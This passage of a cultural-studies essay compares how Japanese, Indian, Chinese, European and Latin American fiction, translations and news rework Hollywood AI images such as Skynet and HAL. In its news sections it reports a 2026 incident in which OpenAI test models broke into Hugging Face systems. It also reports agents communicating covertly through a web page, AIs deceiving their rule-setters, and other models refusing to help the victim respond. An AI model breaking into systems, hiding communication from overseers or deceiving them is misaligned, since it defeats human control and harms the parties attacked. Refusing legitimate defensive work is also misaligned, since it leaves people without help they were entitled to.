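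These writers still had access to foreign ideas. The word "robot" reached Japan in 1924, according to Red Circle Authors' *The Uncanny Valley*, and Japanese authors have written robot stories ever since, with a few even earlier. Kemiksiz, who studied the fiction behind Japan's humanoid robots, includes the Laws of Robotics among that fiction's conventional ideas. Those laws come from the American writer Isaac Asimov, and they forbid the kind of harm that the T-800, another American creation, does to people.

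It can be hard to tell which tradition a story belongs to. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* cites *Cyborg She* (2008) and the television series *Ando Lloyd* as examples of stories about robots who become people's partners. In both, someone in the future sends a robot back in time to protect a person in the present. *Terminator 2* has the same plot, with a reprogrammed T-800 sent back to guard a boy, but so, roughly, does *Doraemon*, which Japanese scriptwriters grew up with. Without the writers' own accounts, we can't tell whether these stories continue a Japanese tradition or borrow from an American one.

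Victor Marquet-Saget, also writing in the issue that Schneider and Yu introduce, compared five anime from 1980 to 2023 and found that they often balance a fear of creations that turn on their creators with friendlier AI characters. In one of them, *Vivy: Fluorite Eye's Song* (2021), a singing android spends a century trying to stop AIs from massacring humans. Five works are too few to show what is typical of anime. María Vanesa Román Jaime (2024) also studied AI in manga and anime, in *La reflexión ética de la sociedad japonesa*, but she chose works for their importance, so her selection doesn't show what is typical either.

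The examples are probably biased as well as few, because many people have had reasons to promote the friendly Japanese robot. In the 1980s the Japanese called their own country the "Robot Kingdom", according to Christopher Hayes in Pellitteri and Hayes's *Mediatised Images of Japan in Europe* (2019). Hayes compared British newspaper reports with interviews and observations in Japan, and found that the robots existed but the papers exaggerated how much people used them. The Miraikan, a Tokyo science museum founded by a government agency, uses its robot exhibitions to introduce visitors to a national story, according to Brødsgaard (2025) in *Imagining New Futures*. White and Katsuno note that both roboticists and foreign scholars have used closeness to robots as a sign of what makes Japan special.

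Researchers who set out to find differences add to the bias. In 2018 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told the people it invited to a workshop in Tokyo that different traditions "have led to diverging conceptions of intelligent machines". The programme ended with an exercise on cultural differences between East and West. The divergence may well be real, but the organisers stated it as fact before the workshop began. *Imagining AI* came out of the same project, so it is useful for learning which conceptions of AI exist but a poor guide to how common they are.

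Sweeping contrasts between East and West are disputed. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* draws one such contrast, between China's helpful robots and the West's rebellious ones. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019), in *Global AI Ethics*, warn against treating a culture as a fixed list of traits, and point out that most Japanese families, whatever they watch on television, are rather unwilling to have robots look after elderly relatives.

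### What a fair sample would need

A fair comparison would begin with a list of works compiled without AI in mind, such as every prizewinner, every bestseller or every story in a leading science fiction magazine. Researchers would apply the same rule in each language, pick out all the works with an intelligent machine, and study all of them or a random sample. Readers who didn't know the hypothesis would then record what the machine does, who is to blame for any harm and how the story ends. The researchers would keep translations apart from local works, and stories from before 1984 apart from later ones. *Social Robotics in Eastern and Western Newspapers* (de Boer, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) tested the supposed difference between East and West on 120 articles, but those were about real robots.

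The sample would also have to be fairly large. If machines turned hostile in 50% of one country's stories and 30% of another's, researchers would need about 93 stories from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) examines 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019, chosen with seven experts from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan. Of these, 55 first appeared in Japan, 52 in the United States, three in Britain, two in Poland and one in what is now the Czech Republic, while two were released worldwide. The researchers scored each AI on qualities such as friendliness, consciousness and human shape, then used a statistical method to sort them into four groups: humanlike characters, simple machines,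 "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles, and infrastructure.

The groups did not divide by country. The buddy group includes both HAL and Yukikaze, the thinking fighter plane in Chōhei Kanbayashi's Japanese novel of that name. The infrastructure group includes both Skynet and Lacia, a humanoid android in Satoshi Hase's *Beatless* who can manipulate people socially. But Osawa and colleagues did not compare the countries' scores, and their selection rules would have made such a comparison hard to interpret. They wanted variety, influence and uniqueness, and where several AIs were alike they kept only the original. They would therefore have left out Japanese copies of Skynet, however many there were. That is sensible for a survey of what writers have imagined, but a study of Hollywood's influence would have to count those copies.

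A rough check of the published scores shows that the foreign AIs these Japanese experts thought worth including cannot have been overwhelmingly hostile. On a friendliness scale from 0 to 1, the group averages give a mean of about 0.73 for all 115 AIs. Even if every Japanese AI had scored 1, the other sixty, most of them American, would have averaged about 0.49. Osawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards Japan and the United States, and add that American science fiction strongly influences every country, including Japan.

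## The case that imported images take on local meanings

The Egyptian series *Al Nihaya*, which combines a Hollywood cyborg with Egyptian politics, does not fit either of these views well. A third view is that such local reworking is normal, so a T-800 in Cairo or Chennai may not mean what it meant in Los Angeles.

### Glocalization and foreign plots

The sociologist Roland Robertson brought the word "glocalization" into academic use in a 1995 essay. The idea came from Japanese business, where companies used *dochakuka*, originally a term for adapting farming methods to local conditions, to describe selling a product worldwide while adjusting it to each market. Robertson thought many writers on globalisation wrongly imagined a uniform world culture imposed on local ones from outside. He pointed out that audiences interpret American films in their own ways and that Hollywood tailors its products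 to foreign markets. He also argued that local identity is partly a result of global contact, because people learn what is distinctive about their own culture by comparing it with others.

Japan's friendly robots illustrate this last point. Astro Boy is older than *The Terminator*, but the idea that friendly robots are typically Japanese depends on a contrast with unfriendly foreign ones, and the film's T-800 is the most convenient example.

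In "Conjectures on World Literature" (2000), the literary historian Franco Moretti argued more specifically that the modern novel developed independently in only a few places, chiefly Spain, France and England. Everywhere else, he said, it began as a compromise between a foreign form, usually French or English, and local material. Rather than read all these novels himself, he relied on more than twenty studies by other critics, covering four continents and two hundred years, and reported that they agreed. He divided the compromise into a foreign plot, local characters and a local narrative voice. He found the most strain in the voice, because the narrator had to make sense of local people caught up in a foreign plot.

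Other scholars objected, including Efraín Kristal, who replied that poetry mattered more than the novel in Spanish America and that forms don't only travel outwards from the centre. In 2003 Moretti conceded that the English novel had also been a compromise, since Henry Fielding modelled his fiction on Cervantes. Hollywood also makes such compromises. If *The Terminator* retells Čapek's robot revolt, as the Royal Society suggests, Cameron combined a Czech plot with American material.

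Moretti was writing about novels, so his claim applies to films about robots only by analogy. The claim is still more useful here than glocalization because it could turn out to be wrong. Moretti said which part should be foreign and which parts local, whereas almost any mixture counts as glocal.

### Three Indian films

Anubhav Sinha's Hindi film *Ra.One* (2011) fits Moretti's pattern best. Shekhar, a game designer in London, creates a nearly unbeatable villain because his son prefers villains to heroes. The villain escapes from the game, kills Shekhar and hunts the boy, and the game's hero comes out to protect the boy. *Terminator 2* has much the same plot, and its assassin can also change its appearance.

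The name of the villain in the Hindi film *Ra.One* supposedly stands for "Random Access Version One", but it sounds like Raavan, a Hindi form of Ravana, the ten-headed demon king of the Hindu epic the *Ramayana*. The hero's name, G.One, sounds like *jeevan*, "life". At the festival of Dussehra, when Hindus burn effigies of Ravana, the villain remarks that they have to do it every year because Ravana never dies. In the last fight, the villain splits into ten copies of himself. These references change what the machine stands for. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet is a mistake that the heroes try to prevent by destroying the research behind it, but people have to keep defeating Ravana because they can't prevent him in that way.

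*Enthiran* (2010), a Tamil film by S. Shankar also released in Hindi as *Robot*, is harder to divide into imported and local parts. The star Rajinikanth plays both a scientist, Vaseegaran, and Chitti, the android he builds in his own image for the Indian army. Chitti carries a naked girl out of a burning building, and she is so ashamed to be seen that she runs into traffic and dies. Vaseegaran decides the robot needs human feelings, and once it has them it falls in love with his fiancée, Sana. After he destroys it in a rage, a rival scientist rebuilds it with a chip that makes it violent. Chitti abducts Sana from her wedding, kills the rival and builds an army of copies.

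Some of the borrowing from Hollywood was direct. Legacy Effects, the American effects company that worked on Chitti, grew out of the studio that built the T-800 for Cameron. Yuen Woo-ping, who choreographed the fights in *The Matrix*, worked on the action scenes, though he had trained in Hong Kong. The android soldier and its army would also be familiar to viewers of American films. But Sujatha, a popular Tamil novelist who helped write the script, had been publishing robot stories in Tamil since the 1980s, so some of the film's machines may not have come directly from America.

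The moral is further from Hollywood's. Chitti does harm at first because it doesn't understand shame, and later because it feels too much. Its abduction of another man's bride recalls Ravana, who carries off Rama's wife Sita. It could also owe something to *Frankenstein*, in which the creature turns on its maker's bride after he refuses to make it a mate. At the end a court orders Vaseegaran to dismantle Chitti, and the robot takes itself apart. Years later, a schoolgirl in a museum asks why it was dismantled, and its head replies that it had started to think.

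The sequel, *2.0* (2018), nearly reverses Moretti's pattern, with an imported machine and a mostly local plot. The villain is the ghost of a bird expert who hanged himself from a mobile phone mast, convinced that radiation from phones was killing birds. He makes the phones of Chennai fly out of people's hands and joins them into a giant bird. The authorities need Chitti back to fight him. The film takes from *Terminator 2* the idea of turning the first film's killer into a protector, but its target is the telephone industry, and Vaseegaran eventually admits that the villain had a point. India's mobile operators complained to the authorities that the film spread unscientific claims about radiation.

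All three films give Hollywood machines meanings they did not have in Hollywood films. But the sample is biased toward expensive productions. *Enthiran* and *2.0* were each reportedly the most expensive Indian film yet when they came out, and *Ra.One* was also among the most expensive. Producers who spend that much on effects are competing with American spectacle and have more reason than most to copy it.

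### "Skynet Day"

News offers a cleaner comparison than film, because reporters in many languages often cover the same event in the same week. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

The film reference that spread furthest came from an American news agency. The Associated Press (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, called 22 July "Skynet Day". Its reporters, Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr, also mentioned HAL 9000, *Aliens* and *Jurassic Park*, but said that the Skynet of the films was "not at hand". AsiaOne (2026) in Singapore and The Star (2026) in Malaysia reprinted the story under almost the same headline.

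In Turkey, an editor shortened the American article and gave it a new headline, *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The editor cut "for some" and "so-called" from the original headline and removed the sentence saying that Skynet was not at hand, although a later line still describes Skynet and its cyborgs as fictional. These cuts make the Turkish version a little more alarming than the American one, but they look more like cuts for length than the expression of a Turkish view of AI.

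All three publish in English, like the African outlets that run agency copy. The reprints are therefore evidence of the agency's reach, but not of what people read in Turkish, Malay or Chinese.

### The Terminator in Spanish

*OpenAI hackea a otra inteligencia artificial en un ataque "sin precedentes"* (Becerril, 2026), an article on the Mexican website Sopitas, opens its headline with "¿Terminator eres tú?" ("Terminator, is that you?"). Becerril jokes that the model had only needed to add "¡Hasta la vista, baby!", a line that was already mostly Spanish in the English-language film, and follows the joke with an animated clip from *Terminator 2*. Further down, the article contradicts the film it used to attract readers, explaining that the model had carried out its instructions to an extreme rather than rebelling against its creators or disobeying its orders.

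The Spanish technology commentator Enrique Dans (2026) wrote in *La inteligencia artificial no «se rebeló»* that the headlines suggested a will of its own, disobedience and a first rehearsal for Skynet, but that what happened was less cinematic and more important. He found no evidence that a conscious machine had decided to attack anyone. He blamed people for limiting the goal badly, isolating the test poorly and lacking rules that would have stopped it. He was also suspicious of OpenAI, which in his view benefits from the idea of a model so powerful that even its makers struggle to contain it.

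Dans was arguing in Spanish against an image that had reached him through headlines in the American and British press, in *Fast Company*, *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*. His one mention of Skynet shows Hollywood's influence in one sense, because he assumed that his readers would know the name. But anyone who learned about AI from his article would come away with the opposite of the film's lesson. A researcher who only counted film names might take the mention as a sign of Hollywood's influence without noticing this reversal.

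The Argentine site AgendAR returned to the films at greater length after a later incident, in which OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another through a German web page for weeks. *Las máscaras de la IA* (Abel, 2026) opens with Skynet becoming conscious on 29 August 1997, as if reporting history. The essay then retells the plot of *The Terminator* and explains HAL's murders as a radical way to avoid lying to the crew. It also mentions Arnold Schwarzenegger's earlier role as Conan the Barbarian and uses it to mock Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who named his mastiff after the character.

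The joke is Argentine, but the argument is not specifically Argentine. Abel takes it from the researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is quoted at length. She thinks the Terminator appeals to people because they evolved to fear moving things such as tigers and tornadoes, while AI is more likely to do harm in less visible ways, by taking jobs or controlling markets and media. The essay brings the image to a local audience and adds some local colour, but it doesn't give the image a local meaning.

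### The Terminator and the Swordholder in Chinese

*Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, put *The Terminator* to political use in *前所未有的人工智能失控事故！中方救场* (2026). The headline announces an unprecedented loss of control over AI and a Chinese rescue. The story begins with Americans discovering, to their horror, that something like *The Terminator* was really happening in the United States, and adds that American internet users had called the incident a rehearsal for the film. The story presents the source of the rescue as the greater surprise. Leading American models had refused to help Hugging Face respond to the intrusion because they could not tell a victim from an attacker, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Zhipu.

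The *Global Times* used the episode to answer an OpenAI executive who had recently called China's open models a danger. In Cameron's film, Skynet also belongs to the American military, but it threatens all humanity, and an American woman and her son lead the resistance. The newspaper kept the killer machine American but gave the saviour's role to China.

The rescue was probably smaller than *Global Times* made it sound. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI AI模型失控越狱*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, wrote that Hugging Face's own security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the intrusion, and that the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the evidence. Yang names no film. The patriotic story would also work without *The Terminator*, since it depends mainly on the contrast between refusal and rescue. The film adds a recognisable American nightmare, which suits a story about an American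 failure.

A week later, the Guangdong magazine *Nanfengchuang* published He Yi's *AI失控，反噬开始* ("AI loses control, and the backlash begins", 2026). He Yi called the rescue by a Chinese model heartening but thought the safety problem deserved attention too. A still from *The Matrix* illustrated the article, but the important image in the text was Chinese. He Yi accused American AI companies of spreading fear of an AI awakening while presenting themselves as the rightful *zhijianren*, or "Swordholder".

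The word "Swordholder" comes from *Death's End*, the last volume of Liu Cixin's trilogy that began with *The Three-Body Problem*. The Swordholder is the one person who controls a switch that would reveal the positions of Earth and its alien enemy to the rest of a hostile universe. The aliens don't attack as long as they believe this person would use it. When the switch passes to a successor who can't bring herself to use it, the aliens attack within minutes, so everyone's survival depends on one person's character.

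This fits He Yi's argument closely. The article goes on to discuss an American magazine's investigation of whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, can be trusted, and Google's dealings with the American military. He Yi suggests that AI could slip out of control through something as ordinary as signing a contract. *The Matrix*, in which machines have already won, has little to do with any of this. He Yi also doesn't explain "Swordholder" or mention the novels, which suggests that the word works for Chinese readers much as "Skynet" does for English-speaking ones.

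A similar division appears in Zhou Longbin's September essay *三大AI巨头齐呼刹车，令人不安的事情才刚刚开始* (2026), about the heads of three AI companies who had backed a slowdown. Its pictures come from the English-language films *Terminator 2*, *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, while its text cites the well-known line from Liu's trilogy that weakness and ignorance are no barrier to survival, but arrogance is. The line concerns humanity's place among alien civilisations in the novels, but Zhou applies it to people who believe they can control AI for ever.

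Zhou also retells the July incident, without a Chinese model coming to the rescue, as a story about a group whose members obeyed the collective and sacrificed their own results for it. Zhou remarks that the story would be moving if the collective had not consisted of AIs that were deceiving the people who had set the rules.

These two essays are the best evidence in the July coverage that writers can combine imported pictures with a local idea. But "local" needs some care, because Liu has described his own fiction as a clumsy imitation of Arthur C. Clarke, the English writer who developed *2001: A Space Odyssey* with Stanley Kubrick. He Yi also suspects, much as Dans does in Spain, that AI companies profit from frightening stories. On this point, He Yi is closer to Dans than to *Global Times*.

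### Leaving the films out of the search

A search for "Terminator" or "Skynet" finds only articles that mention them, so the results show what writers do with the films but not how common such references are. When the search terms are just OpenAI and Hugging Face, most of the articles found don't mention a film.

In La Télé's *OpenAI : un modèle d'IA pirate Hugging Face lors d'un test* (2026), the Swiss news agency ATS told the whole story without mentioning a film. The Taiwanese outlet ETtoday did the same in *OpenAI坦承AI測試失控* (2026), as did Yang at DoNews. Posttoday's Thai report *OpenAI เผย AI หลุดระบบทดสอบ* (2026) mentions no film in its headline or summary. Neither does Euronews' *Sorge vor außer Kontrolle geratener KI* (2026), the German edition of a story that the broadcaster published in eight languages.

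German headlines offered other comparisons. The news agency dpa presented the model as a cheat who "plays computer hacker", and at least two regional papers ran its report, as Express' *KI von OpenAI spielt eigenständig Computer-Hacker* (2026) and Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Cyber-Zwischenfall* (2026). dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026), from the agency's financial service, opened with a nightmare come true, but attributed it to security experts rather than film directors. The broadcaster ntv introduced Kipper's *"Aufsehenerregend": Warum der OpenAI-Hack die Branche aufschreckt* (2026) by asking whether a dam had burst or the whole thing was a publicity stunt.

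The French technology site Numerama drew on French fiction, not Hollywood's, for the headline of Baba Aissa's *Rocambolesque : OpenAI dévoile comment ses propres agents IA ont piraté Hugging Face* (2026). "Rocambolesque" describes wildly improbable adventures and comes from Rocambole, a rogue in the serial novels that Pierre Alexis Ponson du Terrail began publishing in 1857. Few French readers probably think of the novels when they see the word today, just as few English speakers think of Čapek when they say "robot". Even so, a list of American film titles can miss stories that other languages have already absorbed.

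The exception was a post on LinuxFr, a French site for users of free software. Oliver (2026), in *OpenAI attaque Hugging Face sans faire exprès*, remarked that the scenario recalled Skynet and linked to a website with a countdown to Skynet's arrival, set for 2035. In a note, the moderators added that humans were responsible and that tampering with a computer system could be a crime under French law. Much like Becerril's article, the page combines a joke about a film with an explanation that directs readers away from the comparison.

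Ten of these eleven items mention no film, at least in their headline and summary or opening. But three of the ten come from dpa and its financial service, and most are first-day news reports, which leave less room for comparisons than essays do. Eleven search results are also far from a proper count, which would need a fixed list of newspapers and dates.

OpenAI's description of the incident as "unprecedented" spread more reliably than any film. The word or its equivalent appears in the French, Spanish, Thai and Chinese reports, including the headlines of both Becerril and *Global Times*. This fits the idea that American companies supply the world's picture of AI better than the idea that Hollywood does. The reports also converged without any help from fiction, since the reporters were all working from the same company statement.

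### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about translations, news, surveys and training text.

| Evidence | Hollywood dominates | Local traditions stay distinct | Writers rework imported images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | Names, plots and warnings arrive largely intact, and local writers copy them | Imports sell, but local stories about machines keep their own plots | Names and pictures survive, while translators and later writers change their associations |
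| News | The same films appear beside the same fears in most languages | Journalists seldom mention Hollywood films and use local stories when they want a comparison | The same films appear, but with different targets and morals from one country to another |
| Surveys | People name the same few films and draw similar lessons from them | People name local characters first, and their attitudes differ accordingly | People know the films but disagree between countries about what they mean |
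| Training text | Other languages mostly repeat the English picture | Other languages add machines and plots that English lacks | Other languages add familiar names in unfamiliar arguments |

Counting film titles can test the view that traditions stay distinct, because that view predicts few mentions. It can't separate Hollywood's dominance from local reworking, since both predict that "Terminator" will appear in Mexico City and Beijing. To distinguish them, a researcher has to read the passage around the name and record who the machine is, whom it threatens, who stops it and whether the writer accepts the comparison. Dans and *Global Times* would differ greatly on these points, although both invoke the same film series.

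Reworking also has to follow some pattern to count as cultural. Any two writers will use an image differently, so differences between countries are weak evidence of such a pattern unless they are larger than the differences within each country. The July coverage is too limited to settle this, and the evidence it offers is mixed. "Swordholder" is plainly a Chinese reference, but *Global Times*, He Yi and Zhou drew three different lessons from the same incident while writing in the same language.

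All three views could also overestimate how much fiction matters. If most articles about AI resemble the ATS report, then most French news about AI in a language model's training data will contain neither Skynet nor a French alternative. The model's prior about AI would then depend more on how journalists describe companies and accidents, and adding more languages could add many retellings of the same press release.

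## What translation and dubbing change

Most people outside the English-speaking world encountered HAL and the T-800 in translation. Translators can change a machine's name without changing its story, so a viewer in Paris or Warsaw may know the machine well but not recognise its English name.

The simplest way for a translator to handle a film title, a machine's name or a catchphrase is to keep it. The Danish title of *The Terminator* is *Terminator*, according to the Danish Film Institute's *The Terminator*. Where the script is different, the translator can transliterate the name, spelling out its sound, as in the Russian *Терминатор*. Audiences can recognise a kept or transliterated name when they meet it again, though they may not know what it means. If the translator translates the meaning instead, viewers learn what the machine does but may not connect the translated name with the English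 one years later.

The remaining option is to replace the expression with another that has the same effect. In *Terminator 2*, the T-800's line "Hasta la vista, baby" is funny partly because it is in a foreign language. Spanish isn't foreign in Spain, so the dub there uses "Sayonara, baby", according to the language-learning company Babbel's magazine. This keeps the joke, but a Spaniard who had seen only the dub might not recognize the original line, which Becerril used on a Mexican website to joke about the break-in at Hugging Face.

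*How is Culture Rendered in Subtitles?* (Pedersen, 2005) divides the subtitler's options more finely, into seven. Besides keeping, translating or replacing a cultural reference, subtitlers can add an explanation, make it more general ("a killer robot" for "a Terminator") or leave it out. They can also use an "official equivalent", a version already established in the language, so a single decision can spread to many later texts. A Brazilian subtitler translating a joke about *The Terminator* in another film will probably use the title Brazilians already know, and so will a Brazilian journalist.

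### HAL and CARL

In the French version of *2001*, HAL becomes CARL, short for *Cerveau Analytique de Recherche et de Liaison* ("analytic brain for research and communication"), according to Smithsonian magazine's *2001*. The English name combines "heuristic" and "algorithmic". The French name loses little except a supposed dig at IBM. Each letter of HAL comes just before the corresponding letter of IBM, and fans have long thought this was deliberate, though Kubrick denied it.

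The French dub of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which renames HAL as CARL, also replaces the song the computer sings while an astronaut disconnects it. In English, HAL sings "Daisy Bell", which an IBM computer at Bell Labs sang in 1961 in an early demonstration of synthetic speech. CARL sings "Au clair de la lune", and in the German dub HAL sings "Hänschen klein". Both are children's songs, so the scene is just as sad, but it no longer alludes to a real computer.

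The French dubbed name, CARL, doesn't seem to have caught on in print. Giroud (1968) calls the computer Hal throughout *Ce sacré Hal*, an article published in the weekly *L'Express* in the October after the film's release. A French scholarly book on the film has chapters called "HAL : mythes et réalités" and "Figurations filmiques de HAL 9000", according to a table of contents from École polytechnique (2025). Lecture notes by Boulet, of the University of Lille, mention the dubbed name only in brackets, as "HAL 9000 (Carl en français)". One reason may be that French cinemas also show foreign films in the original language with subtitles, and people who write about cinema tend to prefer that version.

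Giroud accepted the name but rejected the story. She thought a spectacular colour film would help to entrench a "stupid mythology" of the robot that turns on its master, when a computer can only pursue a goal that a human has given it. In her example, a computer ordered to drive a car from Paris to Nice might knock out a bribed mechanic who tried to sabotage the brakes, then look for another garage. But it would never drive to Rouen instead because it preferred Normandy. Her objection reached French readers almost as soon as HAL did, and it did not depend on the dubbing. Enrique Dans made much the same objection to the Skynet headlines of 2026, when he blamed people for setting poor limits on a model's goal.

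### The other names of *The Terminator*

Polish cinemas first showed *The Terminator* in 1987 as *Elektroniczny morderca*, "Electronic Murderer". This title appears on the poster by Erol (1987), which is listed in a Polish poster archive. The distributor may have avoided the original title because *terminator* is also an old Polish word for a craftsman's apprentice. A Polish review in the online library of Teatr NN, a cultural centre in Lublin, uses the Polish title too. Its critic didn't mind the acting of Arnold "Szwarzenegger", an Austrian bodybuilder, because the role mainly required him to look ghastly and shoot a lot.

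*The Terminator* was first released in Poland as "Electronic Murderer", a title that, unlike the English one, reveals in advance that the killer is a machine. But the sequel came out there as *Terminator 2*, and Poles now generally call the first film *Terminator* as well.

Most countries kept a title close to *The Terminator*, according to Babbel, but the film was called *A halálosztó* ("The Dealer of Death") in Hungary and *O Exterminador Implacável* ("The Relentless Exterminator") in Portugal. *The Terminator / B1 / Poland* (Film on Paper, 2015) gives the Brazilian title as *O Exterminador do Futuro*. English speakers usually translate this as "Exterminator of the Future", but *do* can also mean "from the", which fits the plot better. A search for the Brazilian title will therefore miss articles from Portugal, even though both countries speak Portuguese.

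The film database Kinoafisha lists more titles, including the Swedish *Dödsängeln* ("The Angel of Death"), the Dutch *De uitroeier* ("The Exterminator") and the Russian *Киборг-убийца* ("Killer Cyborg"). It doesn't include who used them or when, and it isn't very reliable. For example, it gives the same release date for the United States as for Russia and Ukraine, which were then parts of the Soviet Union.

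*The Terminator* has three main Chinese titles: *Zhongjiezhe* (终结者), "the one who puts an end to things", in mainland China; 未來戰士, "Future Warrior", in Hong Kong; and 魔鬼終結者, "Devil Terminator", in Taiwan. The Hong Kong title leaves out the killing, so it could equally describe the human soldier who comes back to protect the hero's mother or the robot that comes back to murder her.

The word "devil" in the Taiwanese title advertised Schwarzenegger and had little to do with AI. Taiwanese distributors also put it in the titles of his other films, including *Total Recall* and even the comedy *Kindergarten Cop*, so it isn't clear evidence that they reworked the machine as a demon for local audiences. Babbel describes a similar habit in China, where distributors tend to reuse the titles of popular films for new, unrelated ones.

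In *Translation of Hollywood film titles*, Tsoi (2022) made a larger comparison, though not one specific to AI films. Tsoi built a database of 2,472 Hollywood titles from 1989 to 2018, with more than 7,410 Chinese versions from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and sorted their cultural references into five groups: place names, names of people and fictional characters, entertainment, transport and social taboos. The database starts five years after *The Terminator* was released, and it has no separate group for thinking machines.

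### Tianwang

The Chinese name for Skynet is the hardest to interpret. Translators rendered it literally as *Tianwang* (天网), from *tian* ("sky" or "heaven") and *wang* ("net"). The word already appeared in a common proverb, drawn from a line in the *Daodejing*, about wrongdoers being unable to escape heaven's net. In Chinese, the name of Cameron's villain therefore suggests divine justice, an association that "Skynet" lacks in English.

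The state surveillance programme with the same name dates from 2005. It grew out of Safe Cities, a national video surveillance campaign that the police had begun two years earlier, according to ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*. In 2017 Chinese state television said the country had more than 20 million surveillance cameras and called them "China's Skynet".

Several English-language sources trace the Tianwang programme's name to the *Terminator* films. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* does so without giving evidence. VICE's *The Police Loves Naming Its Spying Tools Skynet* lists Tianwang among projects named after the films' villain, alongside a Californian sheriff's scheme to photograph every vehicle entering or leaving the county. The Debrief's *600 Million Camera Skynet to Spy on Lunar Activity* calls the programme "paradoxically named" after the films' AI.

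*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* contrasts a Chinese public that welcomes AI surveillance with a Western public that science fiction has taught to fear it. The name would be a striking example of that contrast if the police had happily borrowed it from the film's genocidal computer, but if they were only quoting a proverb, it is not evidence of how Chinese people see the film.

The proverb is the more likely source. Police have a more obvious reason to advertise a net that no criminal escapes than a computer that exterminates its makers. Chinese institutions have also given similar projects names from Chinese sources. The surveillance programme Sharp Eyes revived Mao Zedong's slogan "The people have sharp eyes", according to CSET's *Sharp Eyes Surveillance Program Expands Dramatically*. In 2020 the telecoms company China Mobile launched a line of smart cameras called *Qianliyan*, "thousand-mile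 eyes", according to Urbanomic's *Technologies of Clairvoyance*. Qianliyan is a far-sighted guardian in Chinese mythology.

In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security used the name Tianwang again, for a campaign to bring people it accused of financial crimes back from abroad. This is even better evidence that the name comes from the proverb, since the proverb suits a hunt for fugitives and the film would be an odd source.

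*The Terminator* could still have influenced the name. The film was twenty-one years old when the camera programme began, so officials could have known it, and some may have liked the resemblance. A ministry document from about 2005 explaining the name would settle the question, but neither VICE nor *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* cites one.

Some of the confusion may come from a private company. *Skynet 天網*, a University of Hong Kong glossary entry, includes two press cuttings from September 2017: a Chinese one from *Ming Pao* about the state's cameras, and an English one from *The Economist* about a wall of video screens at the face-recognition firm Megvii, called "Skynet" after the AI in the *Terminator* films. The state programme also uses Megvii's software, according to Fortune's *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018). A reporter could easily confuse the company's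 Skynet, which apparently got its name from Hollywood, with the government's, which probably got its name from a proverb.

Translation into English makes the mistake even easier to make. Fortune found "troubling inferences" in the name of China's Skynet programme, but those inferences depend on the English word. Leaders MENA's *A Not-So-Heavenly Net* gives the literal meaning as "net of heaven" and quotes the Chinese saying. If English-language reporters had generally used "Heaven's Net", few of their readers would have thought of the film, so the translation from Chinese may have introduced the Hollywood reference in this case.

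### What a word count gets wrong

A researcher who counts uses of 天网 ("Skynet") in Chinese newspapers to measure Hollywood's influence will also count references to police cameras, fugitives and proverbs. If, hypothetically, 1,000 articles contained the word and it referred to the film in only 40 of them, the count would be 25 times the true number.

Limiting the search to articles that also contain "AI" would not help much, because the state network uses AI to recognise faces. It would at least exclude cases like a 2013 petition on the White House website, which had the proverb as its title and mentioned neither films nor cameras. Requiring the word "Terminator" as well would remove most of the false matches, but it would also remove articles whose writers expected readers to recognise Skynet without it. Those articles are the best evidence that the name has become a stock reference.

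Other translated names cause errors in both directions.

| Search term | Unrelated uses it catches | References it misses |
|---|---|---|
| HAL, in French | An online archive of research papers | CARL |
| Terminator, in Polish | A craftsman's apprentice | *Elektroniczny morderca* |
| Exterminador, in Portuguese | Pest controllers and the Bible's exterminating angel | Articles that use the English title |
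| 终结者, in Chinese | Any product or athlete that finishes off a rival | Hong Kong's "Future Warrior" |
| 哈尔, a Chinese transliteration of HAL | The city of Harbin and the wizard in *Howl's Moving Castle* | Articles that write HAL in Latin letters |

The French archive HAL is a particularly awkward case because it shares its name with the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Université Paris 1's *Having Hell with HAL* (2022), an English lesson for academics who have to upload their publications, jokes that the archive "surely" took its name from the computer that refuses to open the doors. It explains that HAL 9000 is the English name of CARL 500. A single page can therefore mention the archive, the film and both names of the computer, and only a reader can tell which is which. Machine-translated web pages may add literal versions of names that no human translator has used.

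To avoid most of these errors, researchers would need a dated list of every name a film has had in each language, and readers to check a random sample of the matches. If only 4% of the sampled uses of 天网 referred to the film, they could count 4% of the total. They would need a separate list and sample for each language and period, because the Polish list for 1987 would be wrong for 2026.

### What the cases favour

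No well-known study follows an AI film through several dubbed versions and measures what audiences understand or recognise afterwards. Pedersen's model classifies what subtitlers do, and Tsoi's database contains titles, so neither can show whether a French viewer of the dub recognises "HAL" in a headline. A researcher could find out fairly cheaply by showing people short passages that mention HAL or CARL and asking what the name refers to.

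These cases slightly favour the view that Hollywood dominates. If translators were reworking imported images, familiar names should have survived with new associations. Instead, the names mostly changed while the associations stayed the same, so CARL still murdered the crew and the Electronic Murderer still hunted its victim through Los Angeles. In France and Poland, the original names later replaced the translated ones in at least some writing, a small example of convergence.

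Tianwang fits the idea of local reworking better, because a literal translation gave an American villain the name of a Chinese instrument of justice. It is unknown whether Chinese audiences notice this when they watch the film. Of these cases, only the surveillance programme supports the view that local traditions stay distinct, because its name looks like Hollywood's in English but probably has a much older Chinese source. But translated films are a poor test of that view, which is mainly about the original stories that Polish or Chinese writers tell.

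## How often news outside English uses film images of AI

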